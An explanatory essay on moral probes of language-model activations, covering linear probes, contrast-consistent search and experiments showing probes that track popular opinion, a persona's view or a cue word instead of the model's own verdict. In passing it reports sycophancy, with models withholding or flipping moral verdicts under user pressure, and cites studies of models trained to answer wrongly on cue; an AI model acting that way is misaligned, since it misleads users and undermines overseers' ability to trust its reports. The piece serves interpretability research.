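# Moral Probes That Read Popular Opinion or a Character's View Instead of the Model's Own Verdict

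## Moral probes and the views they might report

A moral probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model represents an action as right or wrong. Researchers use moral probes because a model's written answer to a moral question may not reflect its underlying judgment, if it has one. But a probe can score well on its test items while tracking something else, such as what most people think, what a character in the prompt believes, or a single conspicuous word.

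### Activations and linear probes

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of stages called layers. Each layer updates a token's list using the numbers already in it and information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It has about two thousand numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one.

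In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the usual view that each property a model tracks corresponds to a direction in the space of its activations. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more salient the property is for the text at hand. If "this act is wrong" is one of these properties, a probe only has to find its direction to detect it.

A linear probe looks for it in the simplest way available. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

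$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant. Suppose activations had only two entries, and the probe had weights (2, 1) and constant −0.4. A sentence with activation (1.2, −0.5) gives a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. Another with activation (−0.6, 0.3) gives a sum of −1.3 and a score of 0.21. If high scores mean "wrong" and the cut-off is 0.5, the probe classifies the act in the first sentence as wrong and the act in the second as acceptable.

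A probe's designer also has to choose which positions in the text to read. Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, read near the end of the sentence. In "The earth is round", only the activation at "round" can hold information about the whole claim. They also favour late layers, reasoning that a model would work out grammar and word meaning before anything like truth. The alternative is to average over all positions, as the basic linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does. Averaging presumably lets one loaded word move the score more easily, because that word then contributes from its own position as well as through the words after it.

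The weights come from training, which can be done in two broad ways. In supervised training, researchers supply labelled sentences, such as 1 for "I read my sister's diary without asking" and 0 for "I fed my neighbour's cat while she was away". The probe gives each sentence a score $p$, and a program shifts the weights in proportion to $(y - p)\,x$, where $y$ is the label. The weights therefore change a lot when the probe is confidently wrong and very little when it is confidently right. After many passes through the sentences, the researchers freeze the weights and test the probe on sentences that were not in the training set.

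That last step matters more than it may seem. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes on 64 sentences each, half of them about a moral theme such as care or loyalty and half neutral, with activations of 2,048 numbers. With 2,049 adjustable values and 64 sentences, some setting of the weights will fit nearly any assignment of labels, even a random one. A perfect score on the training sentences therefore says next to nothing. (These probes separate moral text from neutral text. Noticing that a sentence about a diary concerns morality is a different thing from classing the act as wrong, and only a probe for the latter is a moral probe in the sense used here.)

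Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a supervised probe directly learns to predict labels, which match the truth only where the labelling is right. They therefore want training sentences that nobody could reasonably dispute, and they give "We are morally responsible for our choices" as an example of a sentence that is too debatable to use. Most interesting moral items are also debatable, so a label of "wrong" on one of them records the verdict of whoever wrote the label.

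Unsupervised training uses no labels. Researchers instead impose a pattern that the scores should follow if they express a judgment. Contrast-consistent search, for example, requires the scores for a claim and its negation to add up to one. This allows researchers to train probes on contested questions, where no agreed label exists. But the labels were the only way of specifying what the probe should detect, and without them researchers still have to decide afterwards which end of the scale means "wrong".

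A good score shows that information is available in a model's activations, not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) draws this distinction sharply. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices entirely from an uncle's tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip. The forecasts are accurate and depend only on what the uncle says, yet they are the opposite of what he thinks. A probe is in roughly the same position as the forecaster, with the model as the uncle, because the probe is trained to get the label right using anything in the activations that helps.

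### Why not simply ask?

The obvious alternative to probing a chat model is to ask it directly. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that this is enough, because a model can produce a reply that fits its training without using any internal record of its judgments.

In one stage of that training, people rate a model's replies and developers adjust the model towards the ones rated higher. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, remark that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear. Moral questions give a clear incentive to do this, because the user asking whether an act was wrong has often just done it. According to *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models that judge a person's conduct wrong in a separate evaluation often withhold that judgment when they reply to the person.

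Pressure within a conversation can do the same. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the case of someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. After a verdict of "wrong", the user writes, "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was acceptable." The remark doesn't address the allergy, but models often change their verdicts after remarks like it.

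A probe might also report the view of a character the model is playing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which studies factual claims, opens with the example of a model that denies the Earth orbits the Sun while playing Aristotle. The same model can presumably defend slavery in that role, and nobody would take the defence for the model's own considered view.

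One way to get past a person's insincere answers is to offer a bet and see which side they take. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about them. Bets on moral questions have the further problem that no event would ever settle them. However, researchers have complete access to a model's internal numbers, which nobody has for a human brain. This access makes probes appealing, but whether a probe reveals the model's own verdict depends on what its output tracks.

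### One white lie, five readings

Suppose a model is instructed to play Lucien, a courtier who regards the kind lie as a duty. A user writes that a friend asked for an opinion of his paintings, that the user lied to spare the friend's feelings, and that the user's grandmother Ruth thinks every lie is wrong. The user then asks whether the lie was wrong.

The default assistant is the character a chat model presents when it isn't playing another role. Suppose also that this character consistently calls such a lie a small wrong, and that 30 per cent of adults in the user's country would call it wrong. The values below are invented for illustration.

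| What the probe tracks | What holds in the example | Score for "wrong" | Yes-no reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict | A small wrong | 0.70 | Wrong |
| Popular opinion | 30 per cent of adults say "wrong" | 0.30 | Acceptable |
| An ascribed view (Ruth's) | Every lie is wrong | 0.90 | Wrong |
| A persona's view (Lucien's) | A kind lie is a duty | 0.05 | Acceptable |
| A word in the prompt | The word "lie" occurs | 0.99 | Wrong |

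Ruth and Lucien have different roles as well as different opinions. The prompt describes Ruth, so the model has to represent what she thinks to follow the story. The model is speaking as Lucien, so its written answer will express his opinion if it plays the part well.

A researcher who checks the yes-no readings in the last column against what the default assistant says would mark three of these probes as correct, though two of them don't measure the assistant's judgment. The exact scores would separate the three only for someone who already knew what score each source would produce, because a real probe's output of 0.90 doesn't identify its source.

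Training alone does not determine which of the five sources a probe reads, because they agree on easy items. The assistant, nearly everyone, Ruth and surely Lucien would judge it wrong to bake peanuts into an allergic friend's cookies, and a probe that relied on vocabulary could get the same answer from a word like "deadly". A probe trained on a thousand such items could track any of the five and pass every test made of similar items. Levinstein and Herrmann make the same argument about factual truth. Their list of properties that a truth probe might pick up instead includes "commonly believed", "socially acceptable to assert" and "believed by person X". A probe that tracked any of these would do very well on uncontroversial facts.

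### What "the model's own verdict" could mean

The first row of the table rests on the assumption that a model has its own verdict. One can define that verdict by the model's answers or by its internal workings, and the choice affects what a probe could detect.

If a model's own verdict is defined by its answers, it is what the default assistant consistently says when nobody is pushing it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a reason for choosing this character in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model first learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, with whom users mostly deal. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar procedure for moral dilemmas. It elicits each model's judgment first, then introduces disagreement and observes the effect on that judgment.

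"Steadily" implies more than one asking. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have an exact version of the idea. They put many differently framed requests about the same case to a model and fit one hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, for that case. For a yes-or-no request $j$, the chance of a "yes" follows

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

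where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The values $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ absorb the quirks of a particular framing, and $z$ is what the answers to all the framings have in common. If a single number predicts answers that the fitting did not use, it is useful to describe the model as holding a belief about the case. If the answers do not hang together, no such number will work. Their cases are factual, for instance whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. But the fitting needs only the model's answers and never the truth, so nothing obvious stops anyone from trying it on white lies.

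This definition assumes that a steady answer exists. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, since moral verdicts can flip with the format of the question, such as when the model must choose a label instead of giving free advice. Somebody must then decide which formats count, and that decision may determine the verdict. The definition also assumes that a question can be asked without pressure. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that a model can base its reply on anything the prompt contains or omits, so no wording can reveal what the model "really" thinks apart from the conversation. An assistant trained to be agreeable may also give the agreeable answer every time, even when the user isn't arguing. The definition counts that answer as the model's own verdict and a probe that contradicts it as mistaken, which is an odd result if the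 probe was built because the model's answers were distrusted.

A model's own verdict can be defined by its internal workings, as the state that drives its judgments and conduct. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a parallel idea for truth, in which the model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag to work out what to write. In their imaginary test, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. Researchers then edit its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" is represented as closer to false, and the model recommends a newspaper instead. For the white lie, the matching edit would shift the state from "wrong" to "acceptable". The model should then answer the user's question differently and be more willing to draft a flattering note to the painter. If only the answer changed, the state would drive the model's judgment but not its conduct.

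The internal definition assumes that one state does both jobs, and does them for lying, stealing and breaking promises alike. A model could well have several such states, each with a narrow range, and then "the model's own verdict" would not refer to any one thing. It is also hard to say which state to pick. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not every state that represents something is a belief. The model's representation of Ruth's opinion, for example, drives its output when the user asks what Ruth would say. So the state has to drive output in the way a verdict does, which is hard to specify without looking at what the default assistant says and does when asked for its view. The internal definition therefore probably depends on the behavioural one more than it first appears to.

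Philosophers draw a similar distinction. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which locate belief in internal representations, with dispositionalist ones, which define it by its connection to behaviour. The behavioural definition above is a narrower form of dispositionalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. This covers everything a model does, including drafting notes and answering direct questions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also ties belief to the prediction of behaviour, but warns that a model's beliefs, in this sense, shift with context far more than those of people or animals.

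The two definitions can also differ on whose verdict counts as the model's own. Beckmann and Butlin consider several candidates for what has a model's mental states, including the model as it runs in one conversation and the model under one persona. While the model speaks as Lucien, its own verdict may be inactive if that verdict belongs to the default assistant, but could persist if it is a state of the underlying network.

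Some people deny that a language model has any verdict of its own to define. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, systems that stitch words together without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model only predicts sequences and has no notion of truth or falsehood. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argued in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which these models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model that outputs "it was wrong" has not given a verdict.

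Levinstein and Herrmann think the argument from prediction confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies, and a system that only predicts words may predict them better by keeping track of what is true. They conclude only that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Their reply is weaker for morality, since what helps to predict text about right and wrong may be what people think about it, which is a reason to take the popular-opinion row of the table seriously. Others set aside the question of whether models really have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs", and Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what their probes and behavioural tests measure. A sceptic can accept either usage and still ask whether a score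 of 0.90 came from the assistant's verdict, from Ruth's view or from the word "lie".

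## Why consistency does not single out the model's own verdict

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels. It relies on the idea that a judgment has a logical structure that few other features inside a model share: anyone who accepts a claim should reject its negation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for questions with clear answers, such as whether cats are mammals. But popular opinion can have the same structure, and so can Ruth's opinion and almost anything else that sorts questions into two groups.

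### How CCS works

To build a contrast pair from the question "Is it acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings?", a researcher writes one text, $x^+$, that ends in "Yes" and another, $x^-$, that ends in "No". The model processes the two texts separately, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

These activations should differ in two ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one gives the right answer while the other gives the wrong one. Only the difference in rightness is of interest, so Burns and colleagues try to remove the difference in wording. They average the activations of all the "yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, and they do the same for the "no" texts with their own average:

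$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

A toy example shows what survives this step. Suppose activations have only two entries. The first is +3 if the text ends in "Yes" and −3 if it ends in "No". The second is +1 if the ending matches what most people would answer and −1 if it doesn't. A question most people would answer "yes" gives (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and a question most would answer "no" gives (3, −1) and (−3, 1). With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the "yes" texts average (3, 0) and the "no" texts average (−3, 0). Subtracting each group's average from its texts sets the first entry to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The probe can therefore still read whether an answer matches popular opinion, just as it could read whether an answer is true if the second entry recorded that instead.

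(The balance matters. If most people would answer "no" to every question in the set, the second entry would be the same for all the "yes" texts, and subtraction would remove it too. A set made up entirely of obvious wrongs would leave nothing to find.)

An ordinary linear probe then gives each normalised activation a score $p(x)$, which should be the probability that the text is correct. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of two quantities small, averaged over all the pairs:

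$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to one. If the probe gives the "yes" text 0.9 and the "no" text 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the confidence loss is 0.2², or 0.04. Without the confidence loss, a useless probe that gives every text 0.5 would have a loss of zero. With it, that probe has a loss of 0.25 on every pair. The confidence loss alone would not be enough either, since a probe could bring it to zero by giving every text a score of 0.

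After training, the two scores should both indicate how likely "yes" is to be the answer, but they rarely agree exactly. Burns and colleagues therefore average them:

$$\tilde p(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\right]$$

In the example this gives 0.85, which counts as a "yes" because it is above 0.5.

A score of 0.85 does not measure the model's degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe that scores a statement and its negation at 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving the scores to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. So if the default assistant regards a white lie as a small wrong, a CCS probe that tracked its verdict perfectly would still tend towards the same extreme score for the white lie as for murder.

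Reversing the sign of a CCS probe's weights and constant turns each score $p$ into $1-p$. The reversed probe is just as consistent as the original, so training can't determine which end of the scale means "yes". Burns and colleagues try both readings on the labelled test questions and keep the more accurate one, so a CCS probe can never score below 50 per cent. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, notes that this takes one bit of information from the labels. He also found that it raises the accuracy of probes that have learned nothing, with randomly weighted probes averaging 75 per cent on some easy data sets.

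In 2022, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten data sets. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time, after a correction for bias towards one option, and a supervised probe reached 83.7 per cent. A misleading preamble cut the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS stayed above 80 per cent on that model. Most of the other models were hardly misled. The data sets covered film and product reviews, topic classification, reading comprehension and common sense, but none covered morality. Burns and colleagues left it to future work to study questions that lack clear-cut answers.

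### Two theorems about the loss

The case for CCS depends on the claim that few features other than truth would make both losses small. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this claim wrong in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

Their first theorem applies to any rule $h$, however arbitrary, that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The probe defined by $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$ achieves the lowest possible loss, and its averaged prediction equals $h(q)$.

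To see how this works for a moral probe, let each question ask whether an act is acceptable, and let $h(q)$ be 1 if most people approve of the act and 0 if they don't. In the earlier example, only 30 per cent of adults would call the white lie wrong. Suppose that the rest approve of it, so that $h = 1$. The "yes" text then scores 1 and the "no" text scores 0:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = [1 - (1 - 0)]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{1, 0\}^2 = 0, \qquad \tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}[1 + (1 - 0)] = 1$$

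Hardly anyone approves of baking peanuts into an allergic friend's cookies, so for that act $h = 0$ and the scores swap:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = [0 - (1 - 1)]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{0, 1\}^2 = 0, \qquad \tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}[0 + (1 - 1)] = 0$$

Both losses are zero for both acts, and the probe's output is popular opinion. If $h$ is instead the default assistant's verdict, the value for the white lie changes from 1 to 0 and its two scores swap, but both losses are still zero. They are also zero if $h$ is Ruth's view or Lucien's, or if it is 1 whenever the description of the act contains the letter k. A real probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, but with large enough weights its scores can come as close as one likes. The loss therefore gives no reason to favour the assistant's verdict over any of the others.

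The second theorem extends this result to the imperfect probes that training produces. For any probe, whatever its loss, and any rule $g$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, there is a probe with exactly the same loss whose yes-no readings all agree with $g$. To construct it, we replace both of the original probe's scores with one minus the score wherever its yes-no reading differs from $g$.

For example, suppose a probe gives $p(x^+) = 0.9$ and $p(x^-) = 0.2$. Averaging 0.9 with 1 − 0.2 gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes". Flipping the scores to 0.1 and 0.8 gives an average of 0.15, so the answer becomes "no". The consistency loss is 0.01 both times. The original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it depends only on how close the smaller score is to 0. Farquhar and colleagues see no good reason for this asymmetry. They use a symmetric version instead, which squares the smallest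 of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ and gives 0.01 in both cases. Their second theorem holds for this version.

Levinstein and Herrmann had made a related objection earlier in 2023. The probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to one. This holds for "$x$ is true and most people believe it" and its negation, "$x$ is false or most people don't believe it", and it would hold with any other property in place of popularity. They conclude that coherence can't distinguish a representation of truth from representations of other things, and that requiring all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties without coming close to isolating truth.

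The identity doesn't quite match what CCS measures. CCS compares a claim with its negation, and it may be that neither is "true and widely believed". If $x$ is true but unpopular, then $x$ isn't widely believed and its negation isn't true. A probe that applied this property to each text separately would score both near 0, and its consistency loss would be near 1. The first theorem avoids this problem because $h$ sorts whole questions, and the probe then gives the two texts of a pair opposite scores by construction. The conclusion therefore still holds, but the theorem supports it better than the identity does.

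### Which feature training finds

Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that their two theorems prove only that these probes exist, not that training will find them. A linear probe can read only what a model's activations represent in a simple form, and a model probably has no single direction for "contains the letter k". It may well have one for "most people approve", since that would help it predict what people write.

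When activations contain several features that a probe could learn, training can favour the most prominent one. Suppose that, after normalisation, one entry is ±1 depending on whether the answer matches popular opinion, and another is ±0.3 depending on whether it matches the assistant's verdict. A weight of 3 on the popular-opinion entry gives scores of 0.95 and 0.05 and a total loss of about 0.002. The same weight on the assistant's-verdict entry gives scores of 0.71 and 0.29 and a loss of about 0.08. Larger weights would eventually reduce the second loss too, but training that starts from small weights will make faster progress with popular opinion because its entry is larger, regardless of which entry reflects the model's own view.

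The 2022 results already suggested that consistency contributed little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, a form of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between the two activations in each pair vary most. It does not use the consistency loss, yet it reached 70.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.2 for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues later found that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. They also got CCS to track random words or a character's stated opinion instead of a film review's sentiment.

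Levinstein and Herrmann's probe failed even more plainly, on factual sentences about science and companies. Each contrast pair was a sentence and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A small non-linear probe on LLaMA 30b reached losses below 0.02, which on their own would suggest that it worked, but its accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, it gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 and sentences with one 0.04, although about half of each group were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not", which the normalisation was supposed to hide.

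However, there is some evidence that an unsupervised probe can find more than a model's current answer, at least for questions where there is something to know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) studied models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Both supervised and unsupervised probes of the middle layers still recovered the models' knowledge in those contexts. It is less clear what this implies for moral questions, such as whether a white lie is wrong. A model that answers a sum wrongly on cue presumably still represents the right answer, because it needed arithmetic to learn the task. Nothing comparable guarantees that a model has a stable moral verdict behind its moral answers.

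CCS can find the model's verdict only if the model forms one as it reads. Burns and colleagues note that a model must be able to evaluate a text and must actually be evaluating it. If the model only registers that a text is about lying, the probe has no verdict to find, but training will still produce a probe, possibly one with a low loss.

### How many truth-like features are there?

A truth-like feature is any internal feature that obeys the consistency rules expected of truth. Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, accepted in December 2022 that a model could have more than one. He guessed that the language models of the time represented roughly what a human would say is true and nothing more. He expected much more capable models to also represent what they themselves took to be true. If he was right about the models of 2022, a CCS probe applied to moral questions would have found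 something like what a human would say is wrong, even if everything had gone well.

Burns did not think this was fatal, because he expected such features to be few. Representing whether an answer is true, and whether a human would think so, might help a model process an arbitrary question. Representing what Bill Gates would think would help little unless the prompt mentioned him. Researchers could then list the candidates, perhaps by repeatedly searching for a feature unrelated to those already found. To pick out the model's own belief, they could use questions too hard for any human. The feature for human opinion should be near 50 per cent on these, while the model's own belief should be confident.

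Robert Huben replied in the same month that language models are very good at role-play. A model that can write as an anarchist, a conventional liberal or a religious traditionalist could have a truth-like feature for each of them. Huben thought there could be hundreds of these features, conflicting with one another in complicated ways, and that researchers would struggle to tell which was the model's own.

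Farquhar and colleagues agree with Huben. Models can represent many features, and someone who wants to predict text on the internet would benefit from knowing common superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. They also doubt that adding more consistency rules would help, because a simulated person's beliefs would naturally satisfy them too.

An individual's opinions are more likely to be consistent than a majority's. Suppose that 60 per cent of people think act A is wrong and 60 per cent think act B is wrong, but only 20 per cent think both are. The majority then accepts each claim but rejects the claim that both acts are wrong. A consistency test that included conjunctions could catch a probe for majority opinion on items like these. It would not catch a probe for Ruth's opinion, because her view that every lie is wrong is consistent.

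Roger provides the best direct evidence on the number of features. Roger ran CCS twenty times, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the probes' accuracy declined only slightly. On one model, the first probe trained on all the data sets at once was 92 per cent accurate, and the next, which could not use the first one's direction, was 91 per cent accurate. Roger concluded that many truth-like features exist and that narrowing them down would take far more than a few bits of information. Burns replied that the important number is how many of these probes behave differently. If all twenty sort the questions into roughly the same two groups, they are equivalent for his purposes.

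Burns's reply seems right, though limited, and it shows why Roger's experiment can't settle the dispute. Roger used only data sets on which a supervised probe was at least 90 per cent accurate. Most simulated people would presumably give the same answers to such questions, so twenty probes that each tracked a different person would look much like twenty probes that all tracked the same one. Contested moral questions would be a better test, because probes that tracked different people would give different answers to them.

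Burns's method for identifying the model's own belief works much less well for morality because it depends on questions that the model can answer and humans can't. On hard moral questions, people are usually divided, and many are confident. There is no particular reason to expect the model's verdict to be firmer than the public's, or to treat the firmer of two features as the model's own.

### Why moral questions make it worse

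With factual questions, the one bit needed to fix the sign is cheap. Anyone can look up a few answers and see which end of the scale means "yes". With moral questions, the bit has to come from somebody's moral labels. Suppose two panels label the same hundred acts, and a probe agrees with the first panel on 56 of them and with the second on 45. The first panel would keep the sign and the second would reverse it, and every act that the probe had classed as acceptable would become wrong. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, still fix the sign in much the same way, by choosing the direction with the higher AUROC against the labels. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

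A researcher could fix the probe's sign with acts that nobody defends, like the peanut cookies. This should work if the probe tracks one feature across easy and hard cases. But the assistant, the public and Ruth all condemn the cookies, so probes for all three would get the same sign, and the researcher still couldn't tell whose view the probe reads.

Burns and colleagues describe a way to find which end of a probe's scale means "false" without using labels. If the probe puts two claims at opposite ends, one should be true and the other false, so the combined claim "both claims are true" should be false. The end where the probe puts that combined claim is the "false" end. In principle this could also work for moral claims. But it would work equally well on a probe that reads Ruth's opinions, where it would only identify which end means "wrong according to Ruth".

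Contrast pairs that end in "right" and "wrong" instead of "yes" and "no" would cause a separate problem. Burns and colleagues allow other pairs of labels as long as the two exclude each other, and they used "positive" and "negative" for reviews. "Right" and "wrong" exclude each other, but they don't cover every act. Wearing a blue shirt is neither wrong nor, in the usual sense, the right thing to do. An accurate probe would give both texts a score of 0, and the consistency loss would then be (0 − 1)², or 1, the highest possible. Training would push the probe to classify wearing the shirt as right or wrong. Asking "Is it wrong?" with the answers "yes" and "no" avoids this, but it puts a duty, a harmless choice and a heroic sacrifice in the same group.

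Even a well-built yes-no question may have no yes-no answer. Burns and colleagues say that the confidence loss amounts to the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) reject this law for what a model knows. They define a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, and false if that knowledge gives its negation enough support. If neither has enough support, the statement is neither true nor false for that model.

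Suppose a model's knowledge gives 0.2 support to "this lie was acceptable" and 0.3 to "this lie was not acceptable". A probe that reported these numbers faithfully would have a consistency loss of (0.2 − 0.7)², or 0.25, and a confidence loss of 0.04. Its total loss of 0.29 is higher than the 0.25 of a probe that assigns 0.5 to every statement, and the zero loss of a probe that assigns 1 to one of the two statements and 0 to the other. CCS training therefore favors either of those probes over the faithful one.

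Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested their idea on 16 open models. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else, one for false statements and one for statements that are neither, then combined the three scores into probabilities for the three classes. They found that the signal for "neither" was distinct from those for true and false, and that truth and falsehood are not simply opposite ends of one line. Standard two-way probes often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false.

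None of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements was moral, and the gap they studied is a lack of information. A model's training data contains nothing about Staakess but a vast amount of text about lying. A moral claim could lack a yes-no answer for other reasons. The case may be underdescribed, so that the default assistant consistently answers "it depends", or "wrong" may be vague at the edges, as "bald" is. A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that moral sentences express attitudes and are never true or false. If he was right, an assistant could still condemn an act every time someone asked, but a direction for truth would be the wrong place to look for its verdict. The signal Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found for unknown cities might not respond to any of these cases.

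Canavan and colleagues came closer to moral questions by mixing solutions to school mathematics problems with normative political claims, some typical of liberals and some of conservatives. They applied a range of methods, including CCS, to the model Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the political claims. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), their shorter account, reports that the methods were often at least as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. Some unsupervised methods had simply learned to tell mathematics from politics, which the researchers attribute partly to their unrealistic mixture. One method, which used prompts rather than a probe, classed every liberal answer as correct.

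The same study also tested political statements with checkable answers. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, and the researchers chose correctness labels unrelated to political leaning. Most methods still tracked political leaning. If a model's activations separate left from right more sharply than true from false, a probe for contested moral claims may well track political leaning too, and the consistency loss would not reveal this.

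For comparison, Canavan and colleagues trained a supervised probe with a target of 0.5 for every normative claim. A probe trained this way can indicate that a question has no settled answer, but someone has to decide in advance which claims are normative. The training would also teach the probe to output 0.5 for a moral claim even if the model had a firm verdict on it.

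## Opinions stated or implied in the prompt

The CCS loss does not distinguish the model's verdict from anyone else's, so one sentence in the prompt might determine whose verdict a probe reads. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in five experiments with non-moral items, which asked whether a film review was positive, what a short text was about, or whether a statement was true.

All three of their models are old. T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used, has 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. T5-FLAN-XXL is the same model after instruction tuning (further training on following instructions). The main results come from Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, and mostly from layer 30 of its 80 layers.

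Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two groups of near neighbours. They also used a supervised probe as a ceiling, a generous one because they scored it on its own training items. They ran each method with 50 random seeds. In CCS, the seed sets only a probe's starting weights, so any spread between seeds comes from those weights. Burns and colleagues had reported only the seed with the lowest loss, which hides that spread.

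### "Banana" and "Shed"

The crudest distraction was a random word. Each prompt contained a film review from the IMDb data set and a sentence calling it positive or negative. In the altered version, half the prompts ended in "Banana" and the other half in "Shed". Both texts of a contrast pair got the same word, which was unrelated to the review.

The unsupervised methods classified reviews well with Chinchilla on the plain prompts, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50 per cent, chance level, on the altered ones. PCA and k-means mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The 50 CCS probes fell into two groups, and a substantial number of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word.

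It isn't obvious how CCS could do this. If both texts of a pair end in "Banana", a probe that only detected "Banana" would give both the same high score, and its consistency loss would be large. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model may represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves, and that a combination can differ between the two texts even when the random word doesn't.

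Suppose activations have three entries. The first is +1 if the review is called positive and −1 if it is called negative. The second is +1 if the prompt ends in "Banana" and −1 if it ends in "Shed". The third is the product of the other two. A "Banana" question gives (1, 1, 1) for the "positive" text and (−1, 1, −1) for the "negative" text, and a "Shed" question gives (1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Subtracting each group's average from its texts sets the first entry to zero, as intended, but leaves the third unchanged. A probe with a large weight on the third entry scores a "Banana" pair close to 1 and 0, and a "Shed" pair close to 0 and 1. Its loss is tiny, and its averaged reading indicates which word the prompt ended in.

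The effect varied by method and model. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia texts sorted by topic, PCA and k-means still found the right topic in Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the random word. The random words affected the instruction-tuned model less than the other models, though some of its CCS probes still picked them up.

### Alice's opinion of the review

Farquhar and colleagues next replaced the word "Banana" with something more likely to appear in real data, a character's opinion. The altered prompt introduces Alice as an expert at classifying film reviews and adds, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." Her opinion, randomly chosen to be positive or negative, follows the review. The prompt then asks "What do you think?" and begins an answer with "I think it is". The two texts in each pair complete this answer in opposite ways.

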